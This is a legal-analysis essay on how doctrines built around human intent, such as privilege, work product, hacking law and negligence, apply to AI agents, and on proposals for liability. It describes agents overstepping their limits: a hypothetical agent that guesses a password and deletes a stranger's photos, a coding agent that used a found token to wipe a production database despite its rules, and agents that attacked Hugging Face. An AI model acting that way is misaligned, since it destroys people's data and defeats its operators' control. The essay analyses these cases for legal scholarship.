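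Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December 2026 that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. The ruling fits the order's purpose. The order's safeguards covered deletion, security and unauthorised access, and those risks are the same whether a person sends the file or an agent fetches it. Tillman admitted that he could not vouch for what the provider kept in its own backups.

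Tillman proposed that only an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" should count. Robinson reports that the court replied that his program had intentionally reviewed the documents, so he would lose under that wording too. The judge seems to have had no trouble attributing functional intent to software, though the case did not depend on whether software can have a guilty mind.

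### Legal advice from something that isn't a lawyer

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, knew in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on the likely charges and his possible defences, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

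Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer "for the purpose of obtaining or providing legal advice". Judge Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to regulators.

Rakoff found purpose a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff focused on whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a man who asks a chatbot how to defend himself against fraud charges presumably wants legal advice, whatever the disclaimer. But the other two grounds were enough to decide the case. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use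 Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant can.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, object that under the ruling a defendant would lose the privilege by using an AI translator. The translator case differs at least in the user's purpose, because someone who translates a letter to a lawyer intends from the start to communicate with the lawyer. But Rakoff's point about confidentiality is harder to answer if the translation service has a similar privacy policy.

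The work product doctrine separately protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff assumed that Heppner had prepared the reports for that purpose, but held that the doctrine did not cover them because it exists to protect lawyers' thinking and no lawyer had asked for the reports.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer, and Patti denied the defendants' request for records of her use of AI. A litigant loses work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and Patti wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

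Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell agreed in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). The federal civil rule protects material prepared by a "party", with or without a lawyer. She added that Google hosts millions of people's emails, and courts don't treat those people as having given up all privacy. But she did make the plaintiff name the AI tool he had used with confidential documents. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer followed the reasoning in *Morgan* and blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's ChatGPT records.

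*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls *Heppner* the "lone outlier" and attributes most of the conflict to differences in the facts. That explains the cases where people had no lawyers and acted as their own advocates, but not *Tate*, a June 2026 Texas case in which the litigant had lawyers, as in *Heppner*. According to the law firm Ogletree, the Texas judge said he disagreed with *Heppner* and relied on the wording of the Texas rules.

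An article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association defends Rakoff on the ground that generative AI is an interlocutor. But the work product cases depend on whether an opponent is likely to see the material. Unlike a notepad, a chatbot replies, but its reply doesn't make an opponent any more likely to see the material.

### Which gaps have closed

| Definition | Human it seems to assume | Has anyone closed the gap? |
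|---|---|---|
| "Submit" in the Kansas order | A person who hands over files | Yes, a judge did so by reading the word for its function |
| "Collected" in Defense Department rules | An employee who receives the information | Mostly, because the department rewrote the definition |
| Work product | A lawyer who prepares or requests the material | Yes in four civil cases, but not in *Heppner* |
| Private search | A person who has already viewed the file | Appeals courts disagree |
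| Attorney-client privilege | A human lawyer | Not in *Heppner*, except perhaps where a lawyer directs the use of AI |
| Warship | A disciplined crew | Untested, though other state ships have immunity too |
| Piracy | Crew or passengers | Only partly, through the 1988 treaty |
| "Hostilities" | Troops in danger | No, and two administrations have relied on the gap |

Interpreting a definition by its function closes a gap only if people agree on the function. Rakoff interpreted the work product doctrine this way when he said it protects lawyers' thinking, but Dominguez Braswell thought it also protects people who have no lawyer. Koh also argued from function, since he thought Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution mainly to protect American troops.

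Who interprets the word also matters. Airbnb could take its dispute over "submit" to a judge, who ruled about four months after Tillman's deposition. Koh told the Senate in 2011 that no court had ever defined "hostilities", which left the president's own lawyers to decide whether the 60-day limit applied.

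## Ways to replace or supply the missing intent

A judge can read "submit" to include submission by a machine, but can much less easily read "intentionally" to cover a company where nobody intended anything. Scholars and legislators have therefore proposed changing the intent requirement or how a court can find that it is met.

One case can test most of these proposals. A hotel asks an AI agent to get an old photograph of its filthy kitchen taken off the internet, and tells it to do nothing except send polite requests. The photograph is on the home server of a retired cook whom nobody at the hotel has heard of. When the cook ignores two emails, the agent guesses the server's password and deletes the whole folder, including 20 years of family pictures. US federal hacking law requires intentional access, so it probably doesn't apply to the hotel or the agent's developer.

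### Objective standards for the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI programs have no intentions and that this shouldn't protect the people who use them. The law already has two ways to handle cases where intent can't be known. It can ascribe an intention, as tort law does when it treats people as having intended a result they knew was substantially certain. Or it can ignore intentions and hold people to the standard of a reasonable person.

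Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law normally requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, a court would ask only whether the people and companies behind the program designed, maintained and used it reasonably. Where the law is already stricter, as with negligence, strict liability or the duties of a trustee, the same rule would apply to AI as to people.

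In the cook's case, a court would presume that the agent intended to enter the server and delete the folder. The court would then consider whether the hotel and the developer had taken enough care, for instance whether they should have stopped the agent from trying passwords nobody had given it.

Ayres and Balkin defend this by arguing that the law considers people's mental states to protect their liberty and to avoid scaring them away from lawful, valuable conduct. For example, a newspaper that had to pay for every careless mistake about a politician would print less. Neither reason applies to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be scared.

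But a blogger who uses an AI agent to check a senator's expenses has as much freedom at stake as one who checks them by hand. Ayres and Balkin partly accept this, because they would keep the ordinary rules of defamation for a human who prompts a model and publishes the result. They also say that users must not publish what they "reasonably should know" is false. That is a negligence standard, which the First Amendment rules out when the person defamed is a public official such as a senator.

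The proposal also goes further than its stated principle that nobody should "obtain a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Someone who breaks into a server by accident commits no intentional crime, but under this rule they might be liable for the same break-in if they were careless and an agent did it. Ayres and Balkin's examples are defamation and copyright, where defendants mostly risk money. But they also list criminal law among the affected fields, where a careless person could go to prison under the rule for a crime that requires intent. The simplest fix is to limit the proposal to civil claims.

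Two US senators proposed a similar rule for finance in December 2023. Their bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have replaced scienter in securities law with strict liability unless the defendant "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. A firm whose agent had taught itself to spoof would presumably have had to show how it tested the agent. Congress did not pass the bill.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

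California has taken a much smaller step. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, enacted through AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff alleges.

Nobody was known to have won with that argument, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. Air Canada tried a version of it in the chatbot case, telling the tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and had to pay the passenger about $812.

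The plaintiff still has to prove everything else. If the cook sues the hotel for negligence, he must show that it owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused his loss. If he sues under California's computer crime statute, he must show knowledge. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that defendants would lose the chance to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remain, and the final text expressly preserves both kinds of evidence.

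The hotel can therefore get around the ban by arguing that no reasonable hotel would have expected the agent to guess passwords, which is nearly the same as the banned argument that the agent acted by itself. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and one of the bill's supporters conceded that it would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

The change of wording still helps the cook a little, because the argument is then about what the hotel could have expected, and he can answer that with the developer's warnings or the records of earlier jobs. But the rule covers only civil lawsuits, so it wouldn't affect a prosecution.

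### Negligence, strict liability and the new European directive

Negligence doesn't require intent, but it can leave a harmed person without compensation. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents. If the hotel chose a well-tested agent and limited its access, but the agent still harmed the cook, the hotel wasn't negligent and the cook bears the loss.

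Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose each job an agent does saves a business $40. Even with every sensible precaution, one job in 1,000 does $50,000 of damage to a stranger. The average harm is $50 a job, which is more than the job is worth. A court that looks only at precautions will find no negligence, so the business will keep using the agent at strangers' expense. Under strict liability it would pay $50 on average to save $40, so it would stop. If each job saved $400, it would carry on and compensate the victims. (A court could also hold that using the agent at all was negligent, but judges usually examine how people do things, not whether they should do them.)

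The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters useful activity. In this example it deters only jobs that cost strangers more than they save the business. The objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people other than the one who is liable. A volunteer who runs an agent to find security holes in free software might help many people and still be unable to pay for one bad accident.

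The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness or intent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the court must take into account whether the product can keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that it exists once the claimant shows that it is likely.

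If the cook lived in France, he would therefore sue the agent's developer, not the hotel, unless the hotel had substantially modified the agent. He could do so even though he had never bought or used the product. The Directive counts the destruction of personal data as damage, though national law decides whether he can recover anything for its sentimental value. An agent that guesses passwords after being told to send polite emails seems less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That is a defence unless the country has excluded it, but the claim would be hard to believe after the incidents of 2026.

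The Directive leaves out many of the victims in earlier cases. Only individuals can claim, and data used for professional purposes doesn't count, so Hugging Face couldn't recover anything for its stolen code. The Directive also doesn't cover discrimination or damage to reputation, so rejected job applicants and Scott Shambaugh couldn't claim either. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a program like OpenClaw might be too.

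### Tracing blame through the system's operation

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose keeping the existing requirements and giving courts a better way to apply them. They treat three features of an AI system as proxies for what a court would ask about a person: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. They then graph how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems influenced what happened, and use the graph to divide the blame among the humans.

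In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot sets up several ScraperBots that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user has a defence because they gave a lawful, general instruction and knew nothing about the copying. The developer can argue in its defence that the product has plenty of lawful uses, and nobody can sue the bots themselves.

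Mukherjee and Chang find a precedent in Roman law, under which slaves could do business but had no legal personality. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered. If he had only given the slave a fund to manage, he was liable up to its value. In a modern version, a principal's liability could depend on how much authority it had given an AI agent.

In the cook's case, the graph would show that the hotel asked for polite emails, that the developer trained the agent to finish its tasks, and that no one had made it ask before deleting files. Most of the blame would probably go to whoever could have made it ask. This would be the developer, or the hotel if an employee had switched that step off to save time.

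The framework's proxy for intent is weak because the agent's purpose isn't the hotel's. A missing safety step is better evidence of a person's state of mind, because a person decided to leave it out. But that decision usually shows carelessness, or recklessness if someone had warned them. The framework therefore helps most where the law doesn't require intent. There it could help divide blame among the four companies, which is difficult under any standard, and the same graph could clear a company that had done its part.

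### Agents with legal duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require companies to build agents that obey them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry especially about officials with obedient agents, which they call "AI henchmen". Legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits after they break the law, so it is safer if the agent refuses illegal orders.

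O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could coherently impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, just as it already protects the interests of young children while imposing few duties on them. To answer the objection that an AI agent is only a tool, they imagine a knife that can perceive that someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

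Most legal duties refer to a state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to apply them to AI agents. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its prompt. It could infer intent from the agent's instructions, its written reasoning or research into its internal workings, or let a jury weigh all of these together, as one scholar has proposed for companies. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that an agent isn't proven innocent just because its reasoning contains no guilty thoughts. Mythos 5's convenient beliefs about simulations support this warning.

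O'Keefe and colleagues would also consider dropping the state-of-mind requirement altogether. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to obtain property by a false written statement if the person knows it is false or is reckless about whether it is. They imagine a parallel offence for agents, marked with an asterisk: "deceptive business practice*". An agent would commit it by making the false statement in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. A similar "hacking*" offence would easily cover the agent that broke into the cook's server. The agent can't go to prison, so the consequences would fall on the companies that had to make it law-abiding.

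This works for hacking and lying because both are harmful whatever the reason, but it works badly for spoofing. Without the intent to cancel, spoofing is just placing an order and later cancelling it, which honest traders do routinely. An agent built to avoid "spoofing*" would have to stop cancelling orders, unless someone could first work out what its orders were for.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill cited by O'Keefe and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. A court would still have to decide what that imaginary human intended.

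Another objection is that, in practice, agents don't reliably follow rules. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 the agent ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default, and say the law should therefore require companies to design agents that do. But if no company can yet build such an agent, the requirement amounts to a ban on agents. That may be acceptable for an agent that works for the police, but it is hard to justify for one that sends emails for a hotel.

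### An offence of reckless release

A legislature could make it a crime to recklessly release an AI agent that may seriously harm others. The person who decided to release the agent could then be guilty even if nobody intended the break-in it carried out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised the possibility of such an offence in British law after the attack on Hugging Face.

The idea has precedents in the *Model Penal Code*, which makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, or to recklessly risk a catastrophe with explosives or similar means. Neither offence requires the defendant to want any harm or to know who might suffer it.

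The hotel would be innocent, because its staff bought an ordinary product, told it to be polite and saw no serious risk. The developer's managers could be guilty if tests had shown the agent guessing passwords and they released it anyway to meet a launch date. This offence would also cover recklessness about access, which the US hacking statute leaves out. It would need careful drafting to cover failures of containment as well, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not released them.

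A bigger worry is that the offence would give companies another reason not to test their agents. The legislature could respond by requiring tests and punishing companies that skip them. It could also drop the fault requirement, as Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 does for owners whose dogs are dangerously out of control. But in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose dog ran out and attacked police after they broke down his front door. The court's reason was that nothing he had done or failed to do had contributed to the dog's escape. A company could make the same argument if an intruder released its agent.

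The offence might also catch the wrong person. Mukherjee and Chang note that after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was closest to the car, but she had not designed it or decided to test it on public roads.

### The FTC chairman's view that existing law is enough

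The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which a company can breach without intending to deceive anyone. In its proposed policy on AI companies that secretly slant their models' answers, the FTC stresses that the law is the same whatever the motive, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

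Ferguson set out his view of AI developers' liability in 2024, when he was still an ordinary commissioner. The FTC had accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its customers the means to deceive people, because a business could use its tool to generate fake reviews. Ferguson dissented, writing that he did "not have reason to believe that Rytr violated Section 5", the provision that contains the ban. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, with Ferguson in charge. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC now accepts that a supplier is liable for a customer's deception in three situations: the supplier provided deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law.

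In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Ferguson objected to companies talking about AI agents as if they were people. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as saying that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. Brinsa points out that none of this is law yet. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR and demanded documents from the two developers (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

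Ferguson is right that a company shouldn't escape liability by calling its product a disobedient employee. But his comparison assumes that the tool did what someone told it to. The hotel asked for polite emails, PocketOS had written safety rules, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The Rytr test doesn't fit these cases either, because it concerns whether a supplier should have expected a *customer* to break the law. The FTC would have a better case if the developer had advertised that its agent always asks before deleting anything. That claim would be deceptive whatever the developer intended, though it would have deceived the hotel, not the cook.

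Other laws are harder to apply without intent. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to cover AI agents for this reason, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Relying on lawsuits works only if there is a law to sue under. The White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

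### Fault, deterrence and what a conviction means

Many people think it is wrong to punish someone who did nothing blameworthy. This is a serious objection to using an objective standard for crimes of intent, and to any offence modelled on dangerous-dog laws. A reckless-release offence largely avoids the objection because it applies only to defendants who saw the risk. The objection has little force against AB 316 or the Product Liability Directive, which concern compensation.

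Deterrence is also a bigger concern in criminal law. Managers can't insure against prison the way a business can insure against paying the cook, so they might avoid agents that would do far more good than harm. The FTC made a related point when it set aside the Rytr order, writing that a ban on every product with a conceivable illegal use would prohibit "an infinite variety of innocent and productive conduct" (quoted in Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026).

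Ayres and Balkin's account of why states of mind matter in law leaves out another reason: people use convictions to learn what someone did. They take a fraud conviction to mean that a person cheated. If a hospital manager who failed to check an agent's bills is guilty of the same crime as a swindler, a future employer can't tell them apart. The label can also have legal effects, as it did for Charles Borden, whose extra years in prison depended on how the court categorised an earlier assault. The best solution is to give the lesser wrong its own name, as English law does with causing death by careless driving. A reckless-release offence does this, and O'Keefe's asterisk does something similar.

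### Who pays, and which rules apply

Compensation doesn't establish what kind of act took place. Even if a state paid generously for the deaths of three border guards its sentry gun had killed by mistake, a guard captured while disabling the gun would still need to know whether he was a prisoner of war.

| Proposal | Does it settle who pays or is punished? | Does it settle which regime applies? |
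|---|---|---|
| Presume that the program intended foreseeable results | Partly, because someone must still answer for the program | Sometimes, but it can give the wrong answer |
| Hold people to reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Bar the autonomy defence | Only by removing one excuse | No |
| Strict liability, including the EU Directive | Yes, for the harms it covers | No |
| Operational Agency | It helps to divide the blame | Only if the law accepts the agent's goal as the relevant purpose |
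| Legal duties for agents | Only with further rules on the companies' liability | Only if a court can impute the required purpose to the agent |
| Reckless-release offence | Yes, for punishment | No, the release becomes a crime but the agent's act keeps its old classification |
| Ferguson's tool theory | Yes, if a human gave the order | Yes, if the agent did what the human wanted |

The presumption of intent is the most ambitious of these, and it shows why classification is difficult. The grain company in the corn example could foresee that its large order would lower the price. If an agent had placed the order, a court that presumed the agent intended that result could mistake an honest hedge for manipulation. In the sentry gun example, the presumption could establish an intent to kill the guards but not an intent to wage war, because the latter is a reason for the killing, not a consequence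 of it.

Law-following agents have the opposite problem, because they need the classification before they act. For example, a law-following autonomous gun must determine whether the law of armed conflict or the law on policing applies before it can decide whether to fire.

A legislature can also redefine a legal category so that it depends less on intent, as the EU did when it defined market manipulation mainly by the signals an order sends. The same approach would be dangerous in the law of armed conflict, because a software fault could then be enough to start a war.
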